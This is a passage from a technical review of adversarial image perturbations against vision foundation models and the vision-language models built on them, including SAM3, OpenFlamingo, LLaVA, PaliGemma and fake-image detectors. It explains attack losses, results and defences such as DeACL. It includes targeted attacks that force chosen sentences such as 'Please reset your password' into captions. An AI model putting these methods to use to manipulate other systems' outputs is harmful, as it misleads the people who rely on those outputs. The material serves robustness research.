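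*Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas against SAM3. This newer model also accepts a short noun phrase and outlines every matching object in an image or video. The attack uses text, point and box prompts. It tries several candidates of each type and keeps the one that makes the model most confident. The text candidates are rephrasings written by a language model, the points are on the left, centre and right of the object, and the boxes vary in size. The loss is a sum over the three prompt types.

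The loss doesn't act on the mask. SAM3 contains a detector that scores whether the object is present in the frame and at particular places in it. For each such logit s, the attack minimises

(s − τ)², with τ = log(0.01/0.99) ≈ −4.6

which corresponds to a probability of 1%. In the part of the loss for particular places, box prompts count five times as much as the others because they are the hardest to attack. Further terms keep the three prompt types' probabilities close together and disturb what the model carries over from one video frame to the next. The target τ works like Carlini and Wagner's confidence constant, since it keeps one logit from absorbing all the effort. But the square also pulls logits that are already below τ back up, which a one-sided penalty would avoid.

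Zhou and colleagues computed a single pattern with a budget of 10/255 and added it to every frame of every video, which is harder than altering one photograph. They report mIoU with the true masks. When SAM3 was prompted with phrases, its mIoU fell from 68.48% to 0.00% on the SA-CO dataset. On YouTube videos, it fell from 85.29% to 6.29% with point prompts, but only from 88.28% to 39.62% with box prompts.

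When the prompt is a phrase, the model outputs no mask if the detector finds nothing, so the loss and the score are nearly the same, and "nothing found" is a natural threshold. A box prompt already gives the model the object's location, which probably explains some of its resistance to attack. Video memory seems to explain more of that resistance, because mIoU with boxes fell to 4.18% in the tests on single frames from the same source.

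Long and colleagues avoid choosing prompts for the loss altogether. They set each channel of the encoder's output to zero in turn and measure how much the mask changes, once with a point and once with a box. They keep the channels that matter most in both cases, then push those channels towards negative values with a mean squared error loss. The attack thus uses the mask decoder to choose its targets but only the encoder for its gradients. (The printed update step raises this error instead of lowering it, which looks like a slip in the sign.)

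### The likelihood of a reference answer

A captioning or question-answering model writes its output one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each token's probability depends on the image, the prompt q and the tokens before it. Given a reference answer with tokens y_1 to y_m, the attacker can minimise its log-likelihood:

L_c = Σ_l log p(y_l | y_1, …, y_{l−1}, x, q)

Schlarmann and Hein (2023) used this loss against OpenFlamingo in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*. OpenFlamingo joins a CLIP image encoder to a language model with 7 billion parameters. The gradient has to pass back through the language model to reach the encoder, so each attack step takes a lot of compute.

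The text loss is the cross-entropy from segmentation with tokens in place of pixels, and it has a similar weakness. Making one token far less likely can lower the reference caption's log-likelihood by 20 without making the model's caption wrong. If the reference is "a red bus on a street", an attack that suppresses the opening "a" may only produce "the red bus on a street". The later terms are also computed as if the model had already written the earlier reference words, which may no longer be true.

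Schlarmann and Hein scored captions with CIDEr, which counts the word sequences a caption shares with human captions and gives rarer sequences more weight. CIDEr has a minimum of 0 and no fixed maximum. The best model at the time scored 155.1 on the COCO photographs. To find out what a useless caption scores, they shuffled correct captions among the images and got an average of 3.01.

OpenFlamingo's CIDEr score on COCO fell from 84.01 to 9.59 at a budget of 1/255, and to 1.69 at 4/255, which is lower than the score for shuffled captions. On OK-VQA, a set of questions about images, accuracy fell from 34.72% to 1.92% at 1/255. Given enough steps, the loss works well despite its weakness. In a test on 100 images at 1/255, CIDEr was 38.57 after 10 steps, 19.39 after 100 and 7.49 after 5,000.

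Choosing the reference answer also takes care when people disagree. VizWiz, another question set, has ten human answers per image, and often one is "unanswerable" while others are accurate. Schlarmann and Hein chose the reference from the accurate answers unless more than half of the ten were "unanswerable". With "unanswerable" as the reference, the attack might have driven the model away from a refusal and towards the right answer.

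Some attacks on text have a natural threshold. In a targeted attack, the attacker maximises the likelihood of a chosen sentence and succeeds if the output contains it. At 1/255 and 500 steps, "Please reset your password" appeared in 51.66% of the captions, and at 4/255 it appeared in all of them. A longer sentence about vaccine side effects appeared in 4.0% at 1/255 and 83.8% at 4/255. A yes/no question is also simple, because it amounts to two-class classification with the margin log p(yes) − log p(no).

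### LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision

Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, attacked LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision through their full loss and compared their accuracy on 500 questions from VQAv2, a large question-answering benchmark. LLaVA passes CLIP features to its language model through a simple projection, while Llama uses cross-attention layers.

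| Max-norm budget | LLaVA-1.5 accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Llama 3.2 Vision accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4 | – | 42.8 | – |
| 2/255 | 80.4 | 7.0 | 36.2 | 6.6 |
| 8/255 | 79.0 | 8.4 | 33.0 | 9.8 |
| 16/255 | 76.8 | 10.6 | 36.2 | 6.6 |
| 128/255 | 67.4 | 20.0 | 37.4 | 5.4 |
| 255/255 | 51.4 | 36.0 | 31.4 | 10.2 |

(The last Llama run used a different sample, with a clean accuracy of 41.6%.)

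Llama's accuracy fell by fewer points under strong attacks, so Fox and colleagues conclude that it was more robust in this set-up. They tentatively credit its architecture and larger training set. I would not conclude from these numbers that Llama was more robust, or use them to choose which model to buy.

The attack was probably too weak to measure either model's robustness. Llama's accuracy rose from 33.0% to 37.4% as the distortion budget grew from 8/255 to 128/255, and LLaVA still answered half the questions correctly at 255/255. Both results are signs that the solver was failing. The attacks ran for only 5 to 30 steps, whereas Schlarmann and Hein used 500. Fox and colleagues also write the loss in their update step as a function of the weights, the image and the question, with no reference answer, so it is unclear which answer's likelihood the attack lowered.

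Fox and colleagues measured Llama's clean accuracy on VQAv2 at 42.8%, far below the 75.2% Meta reports, and attribute the gap mainly to details such as prompt formatting. The low starting score left Llama with fewer points to lose. At 2/255 it lost fewer points than LLaVA but a larger share of its clean accuracy, 15% compared with 8%. The scoring was also lenient, since an answer counted as correct if it contained any of the human answers or formed part of one.

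### Attacking only the image encoder

Backpropagating through a language model takes a lot of compute, and the resulting image is fitted to one reference text. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *VEAttack* that images altered to spoil captions did little damage to question answering, and vice versa. Their attack uses only the CLIP encoder and minimises the cosine similarity between the patch tokens of the altered and original images. It took about an eighth of the time of an earlier ensemble of full-model attacks, and it lowered captioning scores by 94.5% and question-answering scores by 75.7% relative to clean images.

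Mei and colleagues chose patch tokens because models such as LLaVA pass these to the language model and discard the class token. An attack on the class token changes the patch tokens only as a side effect. Assuming both attacks change their own targets by the same amount, they derive that this side effect is at most about 3/√n times as large as a direct attack's effect, where n is the number of patches. For 256 patches, this bound is about 0.19.

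They also prove that a linear layer between the encoder and the language model can't cancel the change if the layer's smallest singular value σ is positive, because a feature change of size Δ is still at least σΔ afterwards. This guarantees that the language model receives a different input, but not that its answer changes.

Success then needs a definition independent of the loss. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attacked the encoders of four open models by maximising the mean squared difference between the features of the original and altered images. These encoders hold between 1.6% and 18% of their models' parameters. A separate language model then compared the descriptions of the two images to check whether they had the same content. At a budget of 0.05, it found a different meaning in at least 93% of cases for every model.

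That budget is 12.75 grey levels, well above the 8 levels that people noticed 39% of the time in the one-second test. Calling the changes "imperceptible" is therefore generous. The success rate depends on how often the judge would call two descriptions of the same unaltered photograph different. The targeted version, which pulls the features towards those of another photograph, was judged by a stricter test and succeeded in only 2% to 41% of cases, depending on the model.

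### Why the scores can't be ranked against one another

Belousov and colleagues attacked PaliGemma in the same way, through the output of its frozen SigLIP encoder. The table shows their results for undefended systems at 3/255. The first two rows are for DINOv2 ViT-S and the rest for PaliGemma. SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations in a caption with those in human captions, and RefCLIPScore uses CLIP to compare the caption with the image and the human captions.

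| Output and score | Clean | PGD | MI-FGSM | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, RMSE in metres (higher is worse) | 0.55 | 6.41 | 6.28 | 4.11 |
| Retrieval, mAP (%) | 84.46 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Captions, SPICE | 24.85 | 12.24 | 11.91 | 5.79 |
| Captions, RefCLIPScore | 83.50 | 69.25 | 67.80 | 55.62 |
| Yes/no questions, accuracy (%) | 95.94 | 82.44 | 81.87 | 70.97 |
| Number questions, accuracy (%) | 72.69 | 50.29 | 48.80 | 32.44 |
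| Other questions, accuracy (%) | 77.12 | 51.79 | 50.27 | 32.70 |

PGD does the most damage to depth and retrieval, where the loss is the score or acts on the feature that determines the ranking. For text, SIA is far stronger. This is likely because the language model is not part of the optimisation, so it resembles an unknown network, against which SIA is the strongest of the three attacks. Since the text attacks used no task loss, the text scores are only upper limits on PaliGemma's scores under the best attack at this budget.

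A model can answer about half of yes/no questions correctly by guessing, which makes yes/no accuracy look more resistant to attack than it is. PaliGemma's yes/no accuracy started 45.9 points above this 50% floor, and PGD removed 13.5 of those points, or 29%. If the floor for number and other questions is zero, PGD removed 31% and 33% of the accuracy on them, respectively, so the difference between question types nearly disappears. The same happens under SIA, with losses of 54%, 55% and 58%. The true floors for number and other questions are somewhat above zero, since common answers such as "2" or "white" are sometimes right by luck.

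The 50% accuracy floor applies only to attacks that destroy information. An attack on the margin between "yes" and "no" could flip each correct answer and bring accuracy close to zero.

No similar correction is available for comparing tasks. Depth error grew almost twelvefold and has no fixed maximum, while mAP fell by over 99%, and neither figure can be converted into the other. Even for the same captions, PGD lowered SPICE by 51% but RefCLIPScore by 17%. The attacks also differ in how directly they target the score, so a smaller drop may be due to a less suitable loss. These numbers are enough to compare attacks on the same task and metric, but not to conclude that question answering is safer than depth estimation.

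## What does the attacker gain by knowing the head?

PaliGemma lost much of its accuracy to attacks that used only its image encoder. An attacker in that position has the public backbone f but not the head g, which the owner may keep private. Without g there is no task loss to compute, so the attacker needs a loss on the features themselves. Pulfer and colleagues use a cosine similarity:

L_z(z; z_o) = cos(z − μ, z_o − μ)

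Here z = f(x) is the candidate image's feature, z_o = f(x_o) is the original image's feature, and μ is the average feature of a set of ordinary images. The attacker minimises L_z over all images x with L_x(x; x_o) ≤ ε, so only the loss differs from the task-specific problem. With a vision transformer, z can be the class token, the patch tokens or both.

Earlier attacks of this kind date from 2023. Inkawhich and colleagues altered images so that a foundation model would treat them as unlike anything in its training data. A system that screens out such inputs would then reject them, whatever its task. AdvEncoder looked for a single pattern that spoils the features of many images. Pulfer and colleagues later added a direct comparison with attacks on the head at equal distortion.

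### Why the attack subtracts the average

Suppose features have two coordinates. The first is 10 for every image, and the second is 1 for vehicles and −1 for animals. Moving a bus's features from (10, 1) to (10, −1) makes them those of a typical animal, but their plain cosine similarity to the original falls only from 1 to 0.980. Moving them to (10, 3), which makes the bus even more of a vehicle, gives 0.982, so plain cosine similarity hardly distinguishes a successful attack from a useless one. After subtracting the average feature vector, (10, 0), the similarities are −1 and 1.

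In a linear head, the logit of class i is its value for the average feature plus w_i · (z − μ). Reversing z − μ, which gives a centred similarity of −1, therefore turns every class's lead over that value into an equal deficit. If the bus photograph has logits of 5, 3 and 1 for bus, train and car, and the average feature has 3 for all of them, a full reversal gives 1, 3 and 5, so the system answers "car" without the attacker needing the weights. An attack on the head would more likely have stopped at the runner-up, "train". The few example images that Pulfer and colleagues print fit this pattern. The classification attack turned a bus into a train and a sofa into a chair, while the feature attack turned them into a bottle and a motorbike.

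Centring helped the attack less in practice than the two-coordinate example suggests. The test used Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easy classes, and four encoders of ViT-B size. Centring lowered accuracy after the attack from 9.2% to 6.2% for MAE, but by at most half a percentage point for DINO, DINOv2 and MSN. DINO's average feature lies especially far from the origin, but its accuracy only fell from 5.6% to 5.4%.

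### One altered image, two heads

To compare attacks, Pulfer and colleagues define relative efficiency. Let s_clean be a task's score before the attack, s_a its score after the attack in question, and s_t its score after an attack that uses the task's own head and loss. Then

η = 100 × (s_a − s_clean) / (s_t − s_clean)

Relative efficiency can also be calculated for an attack aimed at the wrong head. On the small DINOv2 model, the attack on the segmentation head lowers classification accuracy from 96.3% to 40.6%, a drop of 55.7 points. The classification attack lowers it to zero, a drop of 96.3 points. The segmentation attack's relative efficiency is therefore 55.7/96.3, or 58%.

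The table gives accuracy and mIoU on Pascal VOC at 40 dB, with relative efficiency in brackets.

| Attack | ViT-S, accuracy | ViT-S, mIoU | ViT-B, accuracy | ViT-B, mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 | 97.0 | 80.8 |
| Features: class token | 7.9 (92%) | 19.2 (86%) | 11.8 (88%) | 23.5 (80%) |
| Features: patch tokens | 0.1 (100%) | 11.6 (97%) | 0.0 (100%) | 7.5 (102%) |
| Features: both | 2.0 (98%) | 13.3 (94%) | 2.1 (98%) | 11.8 (96%) |
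| Classification head | 0.0 (100%) | 19.8 (85%) | 0.0 (100%) | 14.1 (93%) |
| Segmentation head | 40.6 (58%) | 9.2 (100%) | 43.9 (55%) | 8.9 (100%) |

On ViT-S, an attack that uses the patch tokens and neither head is less effective than an attack through the target task's head by 0.1 points of accuracy and 2.4 points of mIoU. The mIoU gap is uncertain because the paper also gives a value of 11.8 for the segmentation attack, which would make the two attacks equally effective. An attacker who knows only the segmentation head does less damage to the classifier than one who knows neither head.

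The attacker loses less in the reverse case, where the classification attack still does 85% to 93% of the possible damage to segmentation. In the example images, the attack leaves an object's outline almost intact and changes only its label. If a bus is outlined perfectly but labeled as a train, its pixels still count as wrong.

Attacking the patch tokens harmed classification more than attacking the class token did, even though it changed the class token less. The class token's centred similarity to the original fell to −0.3 when the attack targeted the patch tokens and to −0.8 when it targeted the class token. This may be because the classification head also used the average of the patch tokens, as some DINOv2 heads do.

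Relative efficiency can't separate the two kinds of attack on classification here, because both reduce accuracy to about zero. A tighter budget would be more informative. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, attacked three vision transformers at 2/255, which keeps PSNR at or above 42 dB. PGD with the label fooled at least 99.8% of the images, and their best attack without it fooled 97.4% to 98.4%, so both were still close to saturation. Neither paper reports the smallest distortion at which each attack succeeds on each image, which would better measure how much knowing the head helps.

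### Attacking an earlier layer

The attacker can also apply the loss to the output of an earlier block. Pulfer and colleagues tried all 12 blocks of the DINOv2 ViT-S at 40 dB. The table shows accuracy and mIoU for some of them.

| Block | Class token attacked | Patch tokens attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5 / 51.5 | 49.9 / 38.8 |
| 3 | 27.1 / 30.5 | 18.7 / 21.3 |
| 5 | 89.8 / 64.3 | 72.6 / 50.1 |
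| 6 | 91.1 / 63.9 | 60.7 / 42.6 |
| 8 | 64.1 / 44.0 | 9.8 / 27.3 |
| 10 | 19.3 / 25.2 | 6.3 / 23.1 |
| 12 | 7.5 / 19.1 | 0.1 / 11.5 |

The last block is the best target overall, as expected, because the heads use its output. Oddly, the third block is a much better target than the fifth or sixth, and Pulfer and colleagues don't explain why. The last block is a good default for an attacker who doesn't know which layer the head uses.

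### Retrieval and larger backbones

Retrieval has no trained head, and the feature attack removes nearly all of the system's retrieval ability. The table shows mAP on Revisited Oxford before and after the attack at 40 dB. Its last two columns come from Pulfer and colleagues' separate experiments on Pascal VOC, which used newly trained segmentation heads.

| DINOv2 model | Easy queries | Medium | Hard | mIoU, feature attack | mIoU, segmentation attack |
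|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 82.1 → 0.6 | 67.3 → 1.1 | 41.4 → 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| ViT-B | 85.7 → 1.6 | 71.7 → 2.0 | 49.4 → 0.8 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| ViT-L | 87.9 → 1.0 | 74.4 → 1.9 | 53.1 → 1.3 | 10.1 | 3.5 |
| ViT-G | 85.2 → 7.4 | 72.9 → 7.5 | 52.3 → 4.2 | 15.3 | 3.8 |

ViT-G, with 1.1 billion parameters, is slightly more robust than the others in retrieval. In segmentation, the feature attack gets weaker as the backbone grows, but the attack on the head doesn't, so knowing the head gains the attacker almost nothing on ViT-S and more than 11 points on ViT-G. Pulfer and colleagues attribute this to the larger feature space, which has 1,536 dimensions in ViT-G and 384 in ViT-S. This is plausible, since more dimensions leave more directions in which a feature can move without affecting the head.

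The pattern seen on DINOv2 also appears on I-JEPA, another family of large encoders. On Imagenette, the feature attack left I-JEPA with 24% to 25% accuracy, and the classification attack left it with 5% to 6%. None of these experiments included DINOv3, whose largest model has 7 billion parameters, so it remains open whether the gap keeps growing at that size.

### CLIP and PaliGemma

In CLIP, the class texts serve as the head, and the feature attack does not use them. At 40 dB, it lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newer test set for ImageNet's classes, from 55.95% to 0.03%, and its top-five accuracy from 83.39% to 0.21%. Pulfer and colleagues also show examples in which the same attack ruins the Segment Anything Model's masks without using its prompt encoder or mask decoder.

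The attacks on PaliGemma targeted its SigLIP encoder at three levels of distortion. BLEU-4, METEOR, ROUGE-L and CIDEr all score a caption by its overlap with human captions.

| Score | Clean | 45 dB | 40 dB | 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, CIDEr | 131.4 | 33.0 | 16.4 | 3.6 |
| Captions, BLEU-4 | 29.6 | 5.8 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Captions, METEOR | 30.3 | 17.3 | 13.6 | 9.7 |
| Captions, ROUGE-L | 59.0 | 32.2 | 27.2 | 22.3 |
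| Yes/no questions, accuracy (%) | 95.9 | 83.4 | 76.0 | 67.5 |
| Number questions, accuracy (%) | 72.5 | 50.6 | 38.7 | 25.6 |
| Other questions, accuracy (%) | 76.9 | 53.4 | 41.6 | 28.5 |

At 45 dB, where the RMS change is less than 1.5 grey levels, CIDEr has already fallen by three quarters. At 35 dB it is close to the 3.01 that Schlarmann and Hein measured for captions shuffled among the images. The captions stay fluent. In one example at 40 dB, the caption changed from three dogs sniffing near a fire hydrant to a cat eating a dead mouse on a table.

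Belousov and colleagues ran nearly the same attack at roughly 40 dB, but their PGD result on "other" questions, 51.8%, is closer to the 45 dB column. They didn't centre the features, and they capped each pixel's change at 3/255. Either could account for the difference. They reached 32.7% with SIA, so PGD on the features doesn't show the full damage an attacker can do without using the language model.

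### When the attack without the head does better

In some cases the feature attack does more damage than the attack on the head. On ViT-B segmentation, it reduced mIoU to 7.5, compared with 8.9 for the segmentation attack, which explains the 102% figure. On Imagenette, it reduced DINOv2 ViT-B's accuracy to 0.2%, compared with 4.4% for the classification attack. Across the 18 backbones in that experiment, it was the stronger attack for eight on classification and for two on segmentation.

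No feature attack could beat an exact minimiser of the true task error, so these results suggest that the task loss is a poor proxy for that error or that the solver stopped before reaching the minimum.

For segmentation, both are likely, since the attack ran for only 50 steps on a loss that approximates mIoU. On all 18 backbones it ended between 3.5 and 3.9 mIoU. A map labelled entirely as background would score about 3.5, because background covers 74% of the pixels and the other 20 classes would score zero. The attack may therefore have caused objects to be labelled as background while leaving the background labels unchanged.

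The Imagenette gap may have a different cause. The paper's classification loss uses the system's own answer c_o as its reference, rather than the true label, so the attack can correct the system's mistakes. DINOv2 ViT-B gets 9.5% of the clean images wrong. If the attack changed every answer and corrected a little under half of these errors, accuracy would be 4.4%.

Two other patterns in the results of Pulfer and colleagues suggest the same thing. Among the four ViT-B models with a published clean accuracy, accuracy after the classification attack rises with the clean error rate, from 4.4% for DINOv2 to 5.2% for MSN, 5.7% for DINO and 5.9% for MAE. On iBOT, it barely changed when the budget grew from 40 dB to 32 dB (5.6% and 5.5%), although a larger budget should have helped a weak solver lower it. Under the same change, accuracy after the feature attack, which has no reference class, fell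 from 4.9% to 0.1%.

The Pascal VOC result doesn't fit this explanation, since the classification attack left no image correctly classified there.

### Fine-tuned backbones

So far the attacker has had the exact backbone. Pulfer and colleagues also fine-tuned three encoders on ImageNet and tested them with images made to attack the original public versions. For LoRA fine-tuning, they added rank-8 matrices to the query and value layers of self-attention. The table gives accuracy on Imagenette at 40 dB.

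| Attack on the public model | Encoder | Frozen | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | DINOv2 | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
| Features | MAE | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
| Features | MSN | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |
| Classification head | DINOv2 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 92.0 |
| Classification head | MAE | 5.9 | 6.1 | 77.1 |
| Classification head | MSN | 5.1 | 6.0 | 75.7 |

LoRA gives little protection. Full fine-tuning stops most of these attacks, but only while the new weights stay secret, because an attacker who obtains them is back in the white-box case. It also gives up the savings that lead builders to freeze a backbone. Knowing the head helps the attacker more after full fine-tuning than it did on the frozen backbone. With fully fine-tuned MAE and MSN, the classification attack leaves accuracy 9 to 10 points lower than the feature attack does.

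*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* tests which facts about a finished classifier help an attacker who already has the backbone. It covers 352 classifiers built on 21 backbones, mostly older convolutional networks. The attacker trains a substitute classifier on the same backbone, makes adversarial images against it and tries them on the target. A wrong guess about whether the builder trained the whole network or only the head weakened the attack most, followed by a wrong guess about the dataset. Whether the head had one layer or three mattered least.

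A plain feature attack on the backbone did better than almost all the substitutes and came close to white-box PGD. The paper also reports that it far surpassed a strong black-box attack, but that comparison means little because the black-box attack had only 10 queries per image. According to the paper, such attacks usually need 1,000 to 100,000.

The paper reports that the feature attack works regardless of how the builder tuned the target, which is hard to reconcile with the 92.4% in the table above. The two studies used different backbones, datasets and attack settings. For a current vision transformer at 40 dB, the numbers from Pulfer and colleagues are the better guide.

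### Video models

Video systems allow a similar comparison. *From Pretrain to Pain* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025; published at AAAI 2026) attacks action detectors, which find when an action begins and ends in a long video. Three use frozen features from encoders such as VideoMAE, and a fourth, AdaTAD, fine-tunes VideoMAE with small added modules. The attacker has only the public VideoMAE-Base and a distortion budget of 8/255.

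The loss adds two terms to the distance between the altered and original features. The first makes it hard to match each altered frame to its original among the other frames, and the second makes the features of neighbouring frames dissimilar. The table gives mean average precision on the THUMOS14 videos under a four-step MI-FGSM attack.

| Detector | Backbone | Clean | Feature distance only | All three terms |
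|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActionFormer | Frozen | 50.4 | 6.7 | 0.1 |
| TriDet | Frozen | 49.9 | 6.8 | 0.4 |
| DyFADet | Frozen | 49.9 | 7.0 | 0.3 |
| AdaTAD | Fine-tuned | 53.2 | 19.2 | 4.1 |

Lu and colleagues didn't run an attack that used the detectors' heads, but on the frozen systems such an attack could have lowered the scores by less than half a point more. Most of the gain over the plain feature distance comes from the matching term. AdaTAD is somewhat more robust but still loses over 90% of its score, which is consistent with the LoRA results for images.

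The attack succeeds less often when a language model follows the encoder. Using the public LanguageBind encoder, it flipped an average of 42% of Video-LLaVA's correct answers across 20 kinds of question. Videos altered to attack SigLIP at 16/255, a clearly visible level of noise, flipped 48.8% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's correct answers and 33.3% of GPT-5 mini's on an action recognition test. Newer models have since replaced both.

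### Attacks on an unknown backbone

An attacker who doesn't know the backbone can make an image for one encoder and hope it works on another. At 40 dB this mostly fails. Pulfer and colleagues tested every pairing of their 18 backbones on Imagenette. The feature attack that transferred best, from DINOv2 ViT-G to ViT-L, left 39.3% accuracy, while the attack in the opposite direction left 68.2%. The classification attack that transferred best, from MAE ViT-L to ViT-B, left 28.1%. Transfer was more likely within a family, and also among DINO, iBOT and MSN, but Pulfer and colleagues found no clear rule. Most attacks across families reduced accuracy only a little.

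They then raised the distortion to 32 dB, an RMS change of 6.4 grey levels, and tried stronger solvers on images made for iBOT ViT-B. Each cell lists two accuracies, the first after the feature attack and the second after the classification attack.

| Solver | MSN ViT-B | MAE ViT-B | DINOv2 ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 40 dB | 80.5 / 74.0 | 60.4 / 53.5 | 86.6 / 85.7 |
| PGD, 32 dB | 75.1 / 63.3 | 49.5 / 44.3 | 85.5 / 83.1 |
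| MI-FGSM, 32 dB | 50.5 / 42.8 | 38.3 / 33.1 | 80.0 / 69.4 |
| SIA, 32 dB | 17.9 / 20.7 | 13.5 / 17.6 | 39.2 / 42.1 |

Against DINOv2, the choice of solver affected accuracy far more than the distortion budget did. Allowing PGD two and a half times the RMS change lowered accuracy by 1 to 3 points, while replacing PGD with SIA, which averages gradients over transformed copies, lowered it by more than 40. A head trained for the same task helps the attacker with PGD and MI-FGSM, even though it sits on a different backbone from the target's, but with SIA the feature attack works slightly better. The drawback is that people in the one-second test noticed about half of the altered images at 32 dB.

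### Depth maps and forged images

In the Pascal VOC results, knowing the head appears to help an attacker very little, partly because of the task. A feature attack mainly destroys information, while an attacker who knows the head can choose what the system gets wrong. But with 20 classes, a system that has lost all information about the image is right only about 5% of the time, so choosing its errors can lower accuracy little further. Knowing the head should help more on tasks where an uninformed answer is often right or nearly right.

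Depth estimation is such a task, because a guess at the typical depth of a room is only moderately wrong. Silva and colleagues attacked DINOv2 at 8/255 with two losses that need no head. One is a distance between embeddings. The other acts on the attention weights A in the last layer, which determine how much each patch draws on every other patch. Up to a constant factor, the attacker minimises

Σ A(x_o) · A(x)

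over all pairs of patches and all attention heads. The sum is small when patches stop attending to what they attended to before. The table shows mIoU on ADE20K and depth error in metres on NYU-Depth, where a higher error means a stronger attack. SegPGD and DepthPGD are the attacks that use the head.

| Attack | ViT-S, mIoU | ViT-B, mIoU | ViT-S, depth error | ViT-B, depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
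| None | 42.0 | 45.0 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| SegPGD or DepthPGD | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.60 | 2.74 |
| Attention | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| Embedding | 2.6 | 4.4 | 1.44 | 1.07 |
| Attention and embedding | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.46 | 1.34 |

On segmentation the attention attack does as well as SegPGD, but on depth its relative efficiency is only 48% for ViT-S and 39% for ViT-B. Even these percentages may be too high, because the attention attack ran for 250 iterations, while the DepthPGD figure for ViT-S matches the 20-step result of Kowalczuk and colleagues. Belousov and colleagues far surpassed that result.

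Silva and colleagues conclude that attention is the better target for tasks with fine spatial detail, and embeddings for classification and retrieval. The segmentation results support this, but their comparison doesn't include a separate attack on the patch tokens. In tests by Pulfer and colleagues, that was the strongest feature attack on segmentation. On depth with ViT-S, the two losses give results only 0.06 metres apart.

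Detecting AI-generated pictures is an even clearer case, because random guessing is right half the time. In *Backbone is All You Need*, Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026) used a distortion budget of 8/255 to attack detectors with a frozen backbone and a two-layer head. The table shows the share of correct decisions that each attack reversed. AUC is the probability that the detector ranks a random fake above a random real picture, so random guessing gives 0.5.

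| Backbone | PGD with the head (%) | Features only (%) | AUC before | AUC after the feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100 | 50 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Swin | 100 | 51 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| DINOv2 | 62 | 28 | 0.83 | 0.63 |

Judging by AUC, the feature attack reduced the CLIP and Swin detectors to guessing, although Musso and colleagues describe the detectors as substantially robust to it. The attack can do little more without knowing which direction in feature space separates real from fake. PGD with the head reversed every decision, so knowing the head makes a large difference to an attacker who wants a particular fake to pass as real.

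DINOv2 resisted attacks better even when the attacker knew everything. Musso and colleagues suggest that its training gives it a smoother loss landscape, but they didn't test this. Their attacks ran for at most 14 steps, and attacks in other studies reduced DINOv2 classifiers to zero accuracy at 40 dB, so a longer run might well succeed more often. Images made to attack the other two backbones reversed only 8% to 10% of DINOv2's decisions.

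The attacker can close most of this gap without the owner's head. Another attack by Musso and colleagues, which uses the backbone and labelled real and fake pictures, reversed 100%, 99% and 56% of the decisions for the three backbones. It still reversed 70% of the CLIP detector's decisions when the attacker's pictures came from a different dataset and the attacker didn't know the detector's data augmentation.

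## Do defences hold when the attack uses the task loss?

In 2024, Kowalczuk and colleagues found that hardening an encoder against feature attacks does not protect every head built on it. This holds even though, on an ordinary frozen backbone, a feature attack often does nearly as much damage as an attack through the head.

### DeACL under two losses

They tested DeACL (decoupled adversarial contrastive learning), a 2022 method that hardens an existing encoder without using labels. It starts from the pretrained encoder f and fine-tunes a copy, f_R, to minimise

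d(f_R(x), f(x)) + 2 · d(f_R(x_a), f_R(x))

Here x_a is an image altered to move the features as far as possible, and d is a distance based on cosine similarity. The first term keeps the new features close to the old ones so they stay useful. The second term keeps the features of an attacked image close to those of the clean image. The builder can no longer use the published weights unchanged but can still share one encoder among many heads.

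Kowalczuk and colleagues fine-tuned a DINO ViT-B/16 on ImageNet in this way and trained a linear head for each task. They ran 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, either on the features or on the task loss. Each cell gives the standard encoder's result, then the DeACL encoder's.

| Task | Clean | Feature attack | Task-specific attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy (%) | 94 → 91 | 1 → 73 | 0 → 2 |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy (%) | 76 → 72 | 0 → 55 | 0 → 3 |
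| STL10, accuracy (%) | 98 → 97 | 0 → 83 | 0 → 23 |
| ADE20K, mIoU | 27 → 24 | 1 → 14 | 1 → 1 |
| Cityscapes, mIoU | 45 → 36 | 6 → 31 | 6 → 3 |
| Pascal VOC, mIoU | 56 → 51 | 6 → 30 | 0 → 2 |
| NYU-Depth, error in metres | 0.61 → 0.68 | 1.28 → 0.92 | 1.79 → 1.71 |

When tested only with the feature attack, the defence appears to give a large gain on every task. The gain almost disappears when the attack uses the task loss, and the defence still lowers the clean scores.

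For example, suppose a feature has two coordinates and the head uses only the second, so the margin is that coordinate's value, 2. After fine-tuning, an attacker can move the first coordinate by up to 10 or the second by up to 3. A feature attack maximises the movement, so it changes the first coordinate and leaves the margin at 2. A task-specific attack lowers the second coordinate by 3, which brings the margin to −1. Fine-tuning can therefore stop the feature attack without making the features stable in the directions a head depends on.

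The exception is STL10, where accuracy under the task-specific attack rose to 23%, above the 10% expected from guessing. STL10's images come from ImageNet, the dataset used for fine-tuning, and Kowalczuk and colleagues think this match explains the gain. It would also explain why the original DeACL paper reported better results, since it used only CIFAR-10 for training, fine-tuning and testing. This is plausible, but STL10 is also the easiest of the three classification tasks, so its images may start with larger margins.

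The attacks used a budget of 8/255, twice the 4/255 used in fine-tuning, so a task-specific attack at 4/255 might have reduced accuracy less. But this difference can't explain the gap between the two attacks, because both used 8/255. Longer fine-tuning wouldn't have closed the gap either. Most of the protection against the feature attack came within about 10 epochs, while robustness to the task-specific attacks barely changed over 100 epochs, except on STL10.

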